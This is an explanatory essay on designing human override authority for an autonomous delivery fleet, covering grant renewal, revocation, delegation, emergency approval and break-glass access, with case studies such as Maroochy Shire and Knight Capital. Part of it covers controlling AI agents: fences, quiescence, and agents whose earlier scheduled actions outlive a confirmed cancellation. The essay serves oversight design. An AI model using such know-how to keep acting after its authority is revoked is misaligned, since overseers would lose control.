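The deadline has also removed authority by accident. A separate emergency concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018, according to the Brennan Center. President Obama had renewed it early, on January 13, 2017, a week before he left office, and the next notice did not appear until March 12, 2018. The delivery company could make the same mistake if an operator renewed a grant early and everyone still went by the original end time. The software should start the new term when the existing grant ends, not when the operator renews it.

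### Does a different approver help?

As an outside check, the 1976 Act let a majority of both houses of Congress end an emergency without the president's signature, but Diamond explains that a 1983 Supreme Court ruling made this impossible. Congress now needs two-thirds of each house if the president objects. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* recounts that both houses voted in 2019 to end an emergency at the southern border, but the president's veto stood.

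Even the original rule let Congress stop an emergency but did not require its consent to continue one. A busy or divided legislature tends to do nothing, which under the Act keeps the emergency going but would end it if renewal required a vote. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, urges Congress to begin limiting these powers, but Diamond expects the president to veto any such bill.

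In France, the government can declare a state of emergency for only 12 days, and parliament must vote to approve any extension. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, parliament extended the emergency six times. It ended on November 1, 2017, after a new law made several of its powers permanent. The votes didn't prevent repeated renewal, but they forced the government to argue its case in public every few months.

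Under South Africa's constitution, the National Assembly can first extend a state of emergency by a simple majority, but later extensions need 60% of its members, and none may last more than three months. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government avoided these votes by declaring a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law, which let a minister extend it month by month, and it lasted just over two years. A strict renewal rule achieves little if people can get similar powers under a laxer one.

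Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, notes that many constitutions give vast powers directly to a head of state who declares an emergency, while a US president's emergency powers come mainly from Congress. Congress could therefore, in principle, attach a stricter renewal rule to them. No study seems to compare how long emergencies last under different renewal rules while accounting for how serious the crisis was, so the effect of requiring a fresh vote remains uncertain.

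The delivery company can make renewal harder without copying a constitution. A supervisor who did not approve the original grant could handle the first renewal, and the operator would have to report what had changed since the last request. From the third renewal on, the safety officer would also have to agree. With only two supervisors, the other might be asleep when the ice is at its worst, so the rule works only because the cautious speed limits stay in force after the operator's grant ends.

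## Revoking authority immediately

An operator's one-hour grant to change speed limits may still have 15 minutes left when a thief starts using it. Revocation should end the grant sooner, but it is never truly immediate, because misuse can continue through four delays:

1. **Detection:** somebody has to notice that something is wrong.
2. **Decision:** somebody with the right to revoke the grant has to decide to do so.
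3. **Propagation:** the withdrawal has to reach every device that would obey the grant.
4. **Completion:** actions that a device has already begun or accepted have to finish.

Let D, J, P and C be the lengths of these delays in order, and let L be the time left on the grant when the misuse begins. The exposure, which is the time during which misuse can continue, is at most:

min(L, D + J + P) + C

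Suppose the thief starts at 07:00, detection takes 10 minutes, and the decision and propagation take five minutes each. Revocation would take effect everywhere at 07:20, but the grant expires at 07:15. Actions under way take another two minutes to finish, so the exposure lasts 17 minutes. With no expiry, it would last 22.

Instant propagation would not help the company here, because detection and decision alone use up the 15 minutes. If the thief had stolen standing authority, reducing any of the delays would shorten the time the thief could use it.

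The bound holds only if the thief cannot renew the grant and the vehicles' clocks are accurate. It limits how long the thief can keep acting, but the thief's changes may last longer.

### Getting the withdrawal to every vehicle

A vehicle can check every command with a central server before obeying it. A revocation then takes effect almost immediately, but each command is delayed until the server answers. Web browsers have long made similar checks, and the security blog ImperialViolet (2012) reported that the median check took about 300 milliseconds and the mean nearly a second. A vehicle at 40 km/h covers about 11 metres in a second.

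With pushed withdrawal, the server sends revocations to the vehicles, and each vehicle checks commands against its own list. *Atlas* (2026), a system for connected devices from different manufacturers, works this way. Its gateways subscribe to compressed lists of revoked devices and can cut off a compromised device without contacting the issuer of its certificate.

A vehicle can also cache a credential, meaning it checks an operator's authority once and stores the result for a set time. This is fast, but a revocation has no effect on that vehicle until the stored result expires.

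The three methods differ most when part of the network fails. A command may still reach the vehicle when a revocation check can't get through, for example because the login server is down but the radio link works, or because the thief is standing beside the vehicle with a handset.

| Method | Usual delay before a revocation works | What happens when the network fails |
|---|---|---|
| Check at every use | Almost none | The vehicle either refuses everyone or obeys everyone, depending on its settings |
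| Pushed withdrawal | The time needed to deliver the message | The vehicle obeys anyone whose revocation it has missed |
| Cached credential | Up to the life of the remembered answer | The vehicle obeys until the answer expires, then has to check again |

Refusing a command when a revocation check gets no answer is a "hard-fail", and accepting it is a "soft-fail" (ImperialViolet, 2014). Browsers generally chose soft-fail, partly so that one broken server could not cut people off from websites. The 2012 post compares soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because an attacker who can intercept a connection can usually block the check too.

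The delivery company can choose different settings for different commands. A vehicle that cannot check an operator's authority should normally still obey an order to stop, since a wrongful stop usually just blocks a lane. It should refuse orders to restart or to loosen a safety rule. If the company pushes withdrawals to its vehicles, each vehicle should confirm receipt so that the control room knows which ones a thief could still command.

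### Why web certificates got shorter lives

The longest experience with large-scale revocation comes from web certificates, the signed files that let a browser confirm it has reached the real website. A thief who copies a certificate's secret key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires or browsers receive notice that the issuer has revoked it.

Issuers publish lists of revoked certificates, but *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) notes that the lists are too large for browsers to download often. Most browsers also accept a certificate if they ask the issuer's server about it and get no reply. People also cause delays. Industry rules require issuers to revoke a certificate within 24 hours in some circumstances, yet CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) acknowledges that revocation "does not consistently occur as expected", even when everyone knows which certificates are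 affected.

The CA/Browser Forum, a body of certificate issuers and browser makers, voted in that ballot to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. Twenty-five issuers and all four browser makers that voted were in favour. Five issuers abstained, and no one voted against. The maximum fell to 200 days on March 15, 2026, and will fall to 100 in 2027, according to DigiCert's *TLS/SSL certificate validity*.

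If a thief steals a key at a random moment and nobody revokes the certificate, the thief can use the key for half the certificate's lifetime on average. That is 199 days for a 398-day certificate, about 24 days for a 47-day one, and 80 hours for the 160-hour certificates that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, offers.

The drawback of short-lived certificates is that a site becomes unreachable if its renewal fails. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, says that Let's Encrypt has no plan to make the 160-hour certificates its default, since not every site owner has automated renewal. The vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, though it will reduce the maximum lifetime to 45 days by February 2028.

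Revocation has since improved. According to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025), Firefox now stores a compact record of all revoked certificates that appear in public logs and updates it every 12 hours. Mozilla says this has made revocation checking reliable on desktop computers. The record still helps only after an issuer has revoked a certificate. Mozilla also voted for the shorter certificate lifetimes.

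Combining expiry with revocation makes sense for override grants as well as certificates, because revocation works only if several parties act and their messages arrive, whereas a device can enforce an expiry time by itself. But these certificate lifetimes are no guide to how long an override grant should last, because a certificate identifies a website and doesn't give anyone the right to command a vehicle. A 12-hour update would be useless for a vehicle in traffic.

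### Withdrawing authority that someone has passed on

Revocation is more complicated when the person losing authority has already delegated some of it. In 1976, Patricia Griffiths and Bradford Wade worked out a rule for a database whose users could pass permissions to one another. Under their rule, a revocation should leave everyone with the permissions they would have had if the revoked grant had never been made.

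The order of the grants therefore matters. Suppose the safety officer gives an operator authority over speed limits at 09:00, and the operator passes it to a trainee at 10:00. At 11:00, a supervisor gives the operator the same authority. If the safety officer revokes the first grant at noon, the operator keeps the authority that came from the supervisor. The trainee loses it, because the operator's only authority at 10:00 came from the safety officer. If the supervisor had made the grant at 09:30, the trainee would have kept the authority.

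Companies don't always want this cascading withdrawal. If a supervisor goes home ill, there may be no reason to revoke the authority that supervisor gave to operators. In 2001, Åsa Hagström and colleagues classified revocation into eight kinds, based on the combinations of three choices.

| Choice | Milder version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Local: people further down the chain keep their authority, which now comes directly from the revoker | Global: they lose it too |
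| Dominance | Weak: the person keeps the same authority if it also came from someone else | Strong: the person also loses grants from people whose own authority came from the revoker |
| Resilience | Deletion: someone else can grant the authority again | Prohibition: a lasting ban outweighs other grants |

The milder version of all three is appropriate for the ill supervisor. If the company suspects a supervisor of taking bribes, the stronger version of all three is safer, because an accomplice could otherwise restore the authority within minutes. But this kind of revocation also does the most damage to an innocent person.

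AI agents often receive authority from several sources at once. *VERA* (2026) gives the example of an agent authorized by both a scheduling agent and a billing agent. Ordinary certificate revocation would cancel the agent's whole credential and stop its work for both. VERA instead revokes a single link, with signed evidence that other organizations can verify without consulting a central registry.

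A cascade can also stall if the device that should pass it on fails. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes credentials that stay valid only while the parent agent keeps proving it is running. This limits the "zombie window" in which the agents below it can act after losing contact. Like the leases discussed earlier, these credentials depend on accurate clocks.

Revoking an agent's authority in the company's systems may not end the company's obligations to outsiders. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that, under common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorized remains bound to anyone who deals with the agent in good faith without knowing about the revocation. If the delivery company's dispatch agent hires a tow truck a minute after losing its authority, the company might still have to pay. The paper proposes logging separately when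 the authority legally ended and when each system stopped accepting it, which would show how long outsiders could have relied on it.

### Stopping actions already under way

Cancelling a program and revoking its credentials can leave its earlier instructions in force. Suppose that at 05:30 a supervisor's AI agent orders 40 vehicles to restart at 06:00. At 05:40, the safety officer revokes the supervisor's authority. The agent confirms the cancellation and shuts down, but the vehicles have already stored the order and restart at 06:00. In the exposure bound, C is then 20 minutes or more, however fast the revocation travelled.

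*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, September 2026) defines a condition called quiescence, which applies to one source of authority, or "root". A root is quiescent when no further protected action can proceed under the retired authority and the system has accounted for every relevant action that proceeded before the barriers closed. Quiescence does not require other work to stop or earlier actions to be reversed.

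Their protocol has five main steps:

1. A central ledger retires the current version of the root's authority. This "cut" prevents anyone from issuing, delegating or enlarging authority under the old version, but does not stop what people have already ordered.
2. The system finds everything that depends on the retired authority, including tasks, credentials, timers and queued messages.
3. Every place where an action can take effect installs a "fence", a local barrier that rejects any later attempt to use the old authority.
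4. The system matches each message sent from one place to another with exactly one outcome, such as acceptance, rejection or expiry.
5. Each place sends a signed report, and a verifier combines the reports into a verdict.

The central ledger and the vehicles do not need synchronised clocks. The protocol requires that the cut, and any action a vehicle accepted under the retired authority, come before that vehicle's fence. An action that arrives after the cut may still go ahead if it reaches the vehicle before the fence does, but the vehicle must then produce a receipt for it.

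The fourth step is necessary because an order can still be travelling from the control room to the vehicle when both queues are empty. The control room could then report that it has nothing left to send, and the vehicle could report that it has received nothing, even though the order is still pending.

When a task has more than one source of authority, Zhu and Wang record which combinations are enough to authorize it. If either root A or root B is enough, the task's support is {{A}, {B}}. If the task needs both, its support is {{A, B}}. After A is retired, a task that needs only one root can continue under B, but only after a fresh authorization check and an explicit switch that leaves the task unchanged. The explicit switch prevents anyone from keeping the retired authority in effect by relabelling the work. A task that needs both roots has to stop, expire or finish.

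The verifier can return three verdicts. "Quiescent" requires complete evidence, "not quiescent" means it has found something still live, and "indeterminate" means evidence is missing. If 199 of the delivery company's vehicles confirm their fences and the last one is in a tunnel, the verdict is indeterminate, and waiting longer for a reply does not change that. A trustworthy expiry time on the pending order would resolve this without a reply.

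Zhu and Wang prove that the verifier never wrongly declares quiescence if nine assumptions hold. One is that the company has listed every route by which an action can take effect. If the company forgot to list a maintenance port, for example, the proof would not apply, and the search for minimal coalitions would also miss that route.

They also ran 17 test cases on a local ledger with a separate worker program. The most informative cases compared three ways of stopping an action that the worker had already scheduled.

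| What the controller did | Runs | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task and received confirmation | 2 | Went ahead in both |
| Retired the authority centrally, without a fence | 1 | Went ahead |
| Retired the authority and installed a fence | 2 | Blocked in both |

In every run the worker had scheduled the action before the controller intervened, so the difference in outcome came from the fence. The fence also worked in one case where the system restarted and another where a program was using an outdated copy of the ledger. All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang expected. A separately written checker confirmed every result and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had falsified, even though they had recalculated the digital fingerprints to match.

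These small tests checked whether the software follows its own rules. They show that a confirmed cancellation is poor evidence that an action won't happen, which matters to anyone who relies on an agent's report that it has stopped. The protected actions were inert entries in a file, and the tests used no network, outside service or vehicle, so they don't show how long a real fleet would take to reach quiescence or how often a company would fail to list a route.

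A fence also works only if the system checks authority at the right time. If a vehicle checks when it receives an order to turn left, a later fence won't stop the turn unless the vehicle checks again just before turning. Rechecking before the action also suits a restart scheduled for 06:00, but a vehicle halfway across a junction should finish the manoeuvre. FSAR's rule that robots may finish any task they have begun would therefore be too broad for vehicles.

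### The Maroochy Shire sewage attacks

Vitek Boden supervised the installation of a radio-controlled sewage system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, for the contractor Hunter Watertech. He resigned on December 3, 1999, and the local council declined to hire him in January 2000. Over the following months, someone sent false commands to the system's 142 pumping stations. Pumps stopped, alarms failed to report, and about 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled in March 2000.

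Abrams and Weiss reconstruct the attack from court records in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*. Boden drove around the area with a two-way radio, a laptop and a small control computer of the type used in the pumping stations. The control computer belonged to Hunter Watertech. He had no active account to close and did not need one, because the radio network accepted commands from any equipment that used the right software and identified itself as a pumping station.

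Detection took at least 36 days from February 9, when the offences began. People first blamed installation errors, and the contractor reinstalled the system, but this did not help. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), commands were not logged until early February, and the engineers did not confirm human interference until March 16.

The contractor's investigator noticed that the false messages were labeled as coming from station 14, so he gave the real station a new number and began blocking messages that used the old one. The attacker switched to number 1, and the investigator's own computer briefly lost access to the network. Although the contractor knew about the attacks, they went on for another 38 days, until police stopped Boden's car on April 23 and found the equipment.

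The investigator was in effect trying to revoke an identity that the attacker could replace effortlessly. A separate secret key in each control computer would have let the council reject the stolen computer wherever it was, if someone had noticed the theft. The delivery company's vehicles likewise need to check more than a console's claimed name or number.

The damage continued after Boden's access ended. Idaho National Laboratory reports that faults did not return to their normal level until October, and that the attacks cost the council A$176,000 and the contractor more than A$500,000. Boden received a two-year prison sentence. The appeal court set aside six of his convictions in 2002 but left the sentence in place, according to Queensland Judgments.

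### The disabled cars in Austin

The Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, fitted cars with devices that could stop them from starting or sound their horns if a buyer fell behind on payments. In 2010, police arrested a 20-year-old former employee and accused him of using the system to disable more than 100 cars. *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010) reports that some owners missed work and had to pay for tow trucks.

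Unlike the council in Maroochy, the dealership had an account to revoke. Infosecurity Magazine's *Disgruntled employee accused of remotely disabling over 100 cars* reports that the dealership closed the man's account when he left, but that he allegedly got in with another employee's password. Revocation took away his right to use the system and one way of getting in, but not his alleged knowledge of that password.

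The dealership noticed strange changes to its records in mid-February, including an entry for a car sale to the dead rapper Tupac Shakur. When customers began to complain, staff first suspected mechanical faults. The disruption lasted five days and ended when the dealership reset every employee's password, according to Cluley's *Remote hacker immobilises over 100 cars*.

Resetting the passwords would not have started the disabled cars. F&I Magazine's *PayTeck's System Blocks Damage from Inside Invasion* reports that PayTeck, which made the system, also gave the dealership steps for reversing the man's commands. PayTeck's chief executive said some dealers share one login among hundreds of employees. At such a dealer, revoking one person's access means changing everyone's password, and no one can tell from the log who sent a command.

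Both cases resemble the delivery company's situation because a former worker sent commands to remotely controlled machinery. In each, people mistook misuse for a technical fault, so sending revocations faster would have saved little time. When an operator leaves, the company should therefore revoke every credential they held or could have learned. Hardware keys make this easier because someone who has memorised a colleague's password can't log in without the colleague's key.

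### Who may revoke

The power to revoke authority can be misused. A supervisor who wants to push through a dangerous rule change could first revoke the authority of the safety officer who would have refused it. Anyone who can revoke everybody's stop authority can leave the fleet with no human able to stop it.

Speed matters most when the authority can do lasting harm. Any supervisor, or the safety officer, should be able to act without a second person's approval to suspend a colleague's power to change rules, because the existing rules can stay in force while somebody investigates. Taking away the power to stop vehicles should require two people, because a wrongful revocation could lead to a missed override. A malicious operator might stop several vehicles while the second person is deciding, but those stops would be visible and fairly easy to reverse.

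With the earlier illustrative figures, there is about a 3% chance that at least one of the company's three senior people is compromised, and a 0.03% chance that two are. Requiring two of them to approve a revocation is therefore much safer for honest staff than requiring one. But if the target is one of the three, both of the others have to agree, and the chance of reaching both is only 81%. The company might add an outside approver for such cases.

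A second signature doesn't help if both signers want the same overseer gone. The software should also enforce a minimum number of overseers. If H is the set of people on duty who can stop the whole fleet, it should remove person *x* only when:

|H ∖ {*x*}| ≥ *m*

If *m* is 1, the company cannot revoke the authority of the last person on duty who can stop the fleet until a replacement has taken over. This would also protect a corrupt supervisor working alone, so the software should let two people appoint a replacement and revoke the supervisor's authority in a single step.

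Nobody with a rule change awaiting approval should be able to revoke the authority of the person reviewing it. The earlier test for independent approvers can enforce this by rejecting a revocation if the chain behind it shares anyone with the chain behind the proposed change. Finally, the software should alert both the auditor and the person losing authority through a channel that the revoker can't switch off, so that an overseer doesn't first learn of the revocation when the stop button fails.

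### What must be shown before authority returns

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposes a rule for what a weapon's software may do without fresh human input: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." His article was written for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. Under this rule, if jamming degrades the weapon's sensors, the software should immediately lose its permission to attack, and one clear reading should not be enough to restore that permission.

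If permission to fire returned as soon as the signal recovered, an enemy could switch a jammer on and off to control when the weapon may fire. Even without an enemy, a signal that hovers around the threshold could cause permission to be repeatedly lost and regained, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". Before permission is restored, he would require good evidence that persists, confirmation from an independent source, fresh approval from an operator, or some combination of these.

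If each one-second reading has an independent 50% chance of being clear despite interference, requiring ten clear readings in a row cuts the chance that any given ten seconds will restore the permission to about 1 in 1,000. But an attacker who can turn off the jammer for ten seconds could restore the permission every time, so this requirement alone is not enough.

Oktenli proposes that planners specify in advance what evidence each kind of action needs, and that a restored permission be tied to the evidence that justified it. The permission should lapse if the target or the software changes before the weapon fires. He also wants testers to attack the recovery process.

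One objection is that an enemy could jam the weapon continuously to create a safe zone. Oktenli replies that leaving the permission in place would not defeat the jamming and would only let the weapon act on bad information. Without the permission, the weapon could still navigate, observe or return to base. This is a reasonable answer, but a defender under attack might suffer heavy losses if its weapon won't fire. Oktenli offers no test results, and the right evidence will differ from one weapon to another.

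The rule applies to a person's override authority with one change. Leaving a human overseer unable to stop a vehicle may be dangerous, so that power should be restored as soon as someone has confirmed the person's identity and replaced any stolen credential. Before an operator regains the power to change rules, the company should also find out how the misuse happened and check every setting that the operator's login changed. Someone other than the operator and the person who revoked the authority should approve its return.

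The company should then issue a new grant rather than reactivate the old one, because reactivating it might also restore any delegations a thief had made from it. Zhu and Wang's ledger likewise never reactivates a retired version of an authority.

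## Emergencies in which approval comes too late

An approval rule is safe only if somebody can find the approvers, tell them what is happening and get their answer before the harm occurs. Noticing the danger and carrying out the override also take time, so the full condition is:

*n* + *f* + *i* + *a* + *s* < H

Here *n* is the time needed to notice the danger, *f* to find the approvers, *i* to inform them, *a* to get their answer and *s* for the system to carry out the override. *H* is the time between the start of the danger and the harm.

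Suppose the delivery company's approvals take two minutes: 30 seconds to find a supervisor, 50 to explain the problem and 40 to get an answer. That is fast enough to approve a new speed limit on a road where works begin tomorrow, because H is many hours. But if a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h is 60 metres from a pedestrian it has failed to detect, H is 5.4 seconds. An operator acting alone might just stop it in time. At 20 metres no remote operator could, so the vehicle needs an automatic brake that doesn't depend on the control room.

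The cases in between are easier to misjudge. If a bridge has collapsed three kilometres ahead of the vehicle, H is 270 seconds. Allowing 20 seconds to notice and 10 to stop leaves 240 for approval, twice the average of two minutes. But if approval times follow an exponential distribution, about 14% (*e*⁻²) will be longer than 240 seconds. The company should therefore plan around its slowest approvals, since one in 20 would take longer than six minutes.

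Operators rarely know H during an emergency, and estimating it takes some of the time they have. It is therefore better to decide beforehand which kinds of override need approval.

### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, gas from an oil well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. The rig had an emergency disconnect system meant to seal the well and release the rig from it. The disconnect resembles an override because one person starts it and an automatic sequence does the rest, though the rig was not an autonomous system.

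According to the second volume of the federal investigation, from the offshore safety regulator BSEE, the crew detected flow from the well at about 21:42, gas alarms began at about 21:48, and the first explosion came 30 to 60 seconds after the first alarm.

Under the procedures of Transocean, the rig's owner, the driller was supposed to start the disconnect. Transocean's well-control manual defined no role in this for the master, the rig's captain. BSEE found no evidence that anyone tried to start the disconnect from the driller's panel.

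The first volume, the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking*, describes what happened on the bridge. An offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to the well. Command was supposed to pass to the master in an emergency, but nobody announced a transfer. The rig's operations manual gave the master overriding authority on safety, but he did not know he could activate the disconnect.

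After the explosions, the subsea supervisor, who looked after the equipment on the seabed, came to the bridge and said he was disconnecting the rig. The master told him to calm down and said they were not disconnecting. Another manager encouraged the supervisor to go ahead, and he pressed the button anyway. The panel seemed to respond normally, but there was no hydraulic power and the rig stayed attached. About five minutes later the installation manager arrived, and the master asked for and received permission to disconnect. When the master passed on the order, the supervisor replied that he had already pressed the button.

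The master's request for permission therefore did not cause the disconnect to fail. The U.S. Coast Guard says only that confusion over command "may have impacted" the decision. It could not determine whether the master's reaction came from indecision, poor training or the failure to transfer authority. Still, if the supervisor had obeyed the master, nobody would have tried the button for another five minutes. In an emergency where the equipment still worked, that delay could have been fatal.

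The more harmful delay probably came before the explosions. The crew did not start the disconnect until gas had passed the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, and BSEE lists this as a possible contributing cause of the failed response. About six minutes passed between the crew detecting the flow and the first gas alarm. Disconnecting in that time might have limited the disaster, but some gas was already above the valves when the crew detected the flow, and it would probably have reached the rig anyway.

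Another missed override was on the bridge, where the officer who received the gas alarms had the controls for shutting down the engines, but nobody had trained her to use them in response to gas. The U.S. Coast Guard thinks an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosion in the engine area. But a shutdown would also have cut the power that held the rig in position, which could have damaged the connection to the well. She had less than a minute between the first alarm and the first explosion, which was too little time to weigh those risks or ask someone else to, so Transocean needed to decide beforehand whether she should shut down the engines in response to gas.

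### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, its automated order router sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had been installing new software on eight servers, and a technician missed one of them. The new software reused a setting that had once activated an old trading function, and that function was still on the eighth server. It could no longer detect when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept trading. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second.

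Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so a two-minute wait for approval would have cost roughly $20 million, although Knight did not realise the loss at a steady rate. But the SEC does not describe anyone waiting for approval. It found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and no supervisory procedures to guide staff during a serious incident. Technicians tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In the SEC's view, they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

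Senior staff saw a large position building up as the market opened, but the account that held it mixed trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the trades came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error. The first came at about 8:01, which left almost an hour and a half to act, but the firm had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

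Technicians trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. A second person might have questioned this rule change, which was made under pressure. Halting the router first would have given the technicians time to consult someone.

Knight's case therefore supports requiring a second person to check software changes while letting one person decide to stop the system. The SEC says that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the incident. Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

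### The EU's kill function

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) now requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which Knight lacked. A firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. It must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel some orders and leave others.

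Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades and may not stop an algorithm from sending new orders. At Knight, the router would have replaced the cancelled orders almost at once. The regulation therefore separately requires arrangements for shutting down an algorithm, where appropriate, without creating disorderly trading conditions. Firms must also have a policy on using the kill function and test these arrangements every year.

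The regulation spreads authority over several roles:

| Role | Power or duty |
|---|---|
| Trader in charge of an algorithm | Monitors its trading in real time |
| Risk control staff | Also monitor in real time, do not report to the trader and can challenge the trader |
| Compliance staff | Have direct access to the kill function, or contact at all times with someone who does |
| Designated staff member | Re-enables a strategy that the system has disabled for repeating itself too many times |
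| Designated individual, after a check by risk management | Allows an order that the firm's controls have blocked |

Several of these provisions shorten the delays in the time-available test. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event, although a router as fast as Knight's would make about 7,400 trades in that time. Firms must also periodically test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

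The regulation does not say who must hold the kill function or how many people must agree to use it. In *Kill functionality* (2017), ESMA, the EU markets regulator, explains that a firm does not need one button for all its systems, but must be able to withdraw every order at once with a "single decision". A firm could leave that decision to a committee and still have a working kill function if the committee acted quickly enough, but this would be a poor choice for a fault that costs $10 million a minute.

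Letting a blocked order through is deliberately harder than stopping one. The firm may override a block only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, with the check and authorisation listed in the last row of the table. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is not binding, adds that traders should not be able to override a firm's firmest limits, alone or with a third party's consent, unless the firm has first thoroughly reviewed them. It also says that a firm using an outside supplier's algorithm must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. Otherwise the firm would need the supplier's approval for every emergency stop.

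The rules are not evidence that firms stop faulty algorithms faster. In 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' automatic checks on outgoing orders. Most firms had such checks, but their practices varied and were "not always robust". The review did not measure how quickly anyone could use a kill function.

### Break-glass access

An emergency may require an action that normally needs approval. Break-glass access lets a person take the necessary authority without asking first, but they must justify it afterwards. The name comes from fire alarms behind glass. Anyone can break the glass, but doing so leaves a trace.

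Suppose a brief radio failure at 3 a.m. stops 12 delivery vehicles outside a fire station. Operators can steer the vehicles away one at a time, but that would take half an hour. Restarting all 12 would be much faster, but only a supervisor may do that, and both are asleep. An operator selects emergency access and types a reason. The software lets the operator restart only those 12 vehicles, at walking pace and no farther than the nearest parking places. It immediately alerts both supervisors, the safety officer and the auditor. The authority expires after 15 minutes, and the next day the auditor compares the operator's reason with the camera recordings.

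The narrow scope limits the damage if the operator is lying. The alert gives a supervisor the chance to intervene, but if everyone sleeps through it, it only adds an entry to the log. The automatic end prevents the operator from keeping the power after the emergency is over. The reviewer must be someone other than the operator, because an operator who invented an emergency is unlikely to report it.

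The main deterrent to misusing break-glass access is the threat of being caught. That works reasonably well on an operator who wants to keep the job, but not on a thief using the operator's login or an employee who plans to leave the country. The company should therefore exclude from break-glass access any action that could do serious harm before anyone reviews it. For example, an operator should never be able to use it to shorten the distance vehicles keep from cyclists, because no plausible emergency requires that change.

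### When the exception becomes routine

Hospitals use this kind of access because a doctor who can't open an unconscious patient's record may give the wrong drug. But staff may also need it for ordinary work, since patients move between wards and specialists advise on cases that nobody has formally assigned to them. If the normal permissions don't cover that work, staff may use the emergency route every day without intending to snoop.

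Frequent use weakens review in two ways. First, it reduces the share of cases an auditor can check. Suppose the delivery company's auditor has five hours a month for reviewing emergency access, and each case takes half an hour. The auditor can check every case if operators use emergency access ten times a month, but only 1% of cases if they use it 1,000 times. If dismissal would cost an operator €50,000, the expected penalty for one wrongful use falls from €50,000 to €500, even if the auditor recognises every wrongful use they review.

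Frequent use of emergency access also makes misuse harder to recognise. An unexplained restart at 3 a.m. stands out among ten uses a month, but when operators use emergency access 30 times a day and all type "vehicle blocking road" as the reason, a false entry looks like the rest.

Software can do some of the sorting. In 2011, Daniel Fabbri and Kristen LeFevre tested a method that searches a hospital's other data for a reason for each access to a patient's record, such as an appointment between the patient and the doctor. It explained over 94% of accesses in a log from the University of Michigan Health System. If it did as well on the delivery company's 1,000 cases, about 60 would remain, and the auditor could check one in six of them. But the log covered all accesses, and emergency ones may be harder to explain. A nurse who snoops on a patient with an appointment on the nurse's ward would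 also appear to have a good reason.

If the delivery company's operators begin using emergency access every day, the company should find out which ordinary permission they lack and grant it with suitable limits, so that emergency access is once again rare enough to review.

### Letting one person stop the system

The simplest way to avoid late approval is to let people stop a system without it. Many industries give workers "stop-work authority", the right to halt a job they think is dangerous. US offshore rules issued after the Deepwater Horizon disaster require companies to let everyone on a rig use it without fear of reprisal. The equivalent for the delivery company is letting any operator stop a single vehicle, while keeping the higher thresholds for restarting and for halting the whole fleet.

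People do not always use the authority they have. Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report on Deepwater Horizon Fixes Chief Blame on BP* (2011) reports that federal investigators counted the crew's failure to stop work after "multiple hazards and warnings" among the contributing causes. BSEE also lists the crew's hesitation to close the well's valves as a possible cause. The subsea supervisor did press the disconnect button after the master had told him not to, though the rig was already on fire by then. This shows that some people will act against a superior's wishes when the danger is obvious.

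Stopping a driverless vehicle should be easier than interrupting a colleague's work because there is no driver to offend, although a supervisor might still take offence if deliveries are late.

Fear of blame can have a large effect even if the company punishes false stops only mildly. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. As before, W is the harm from a wrongful stop and M is the harm from a missed one. Stopping does less expected harm than carrying on when:

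*p* > W / (W + M)

If a missed stop is 1,000 times as harmful as a wrongful one, an operator should stop the vehicle whenever the chance that the danger is real exceeds about 0.1%. But suppose the operator cares mainly about personal blame and expects ten times as much for a missed stop as for a wrongful one. The threshold then rises to 1/11, or about 9%. When the chance is between 0.1% and 9%, the operator will let the vehicle continue, although the company would want it stopped.

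The company can reduce this gap by promising not to discipline anyone for an honest false stop, and by keeping that promise when a stop is expensive. Stop-work authority can also expose workers to blame for not stopping a job, because after an accident a company may find it convenient to ask why nobody used a right that everyone had. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) includes a section on how the offshore stop-work rules affect workers' liability. An operator who misses a hazard among 33 vehicles should not automatically take the blame for a staffing level that somebody else chose.

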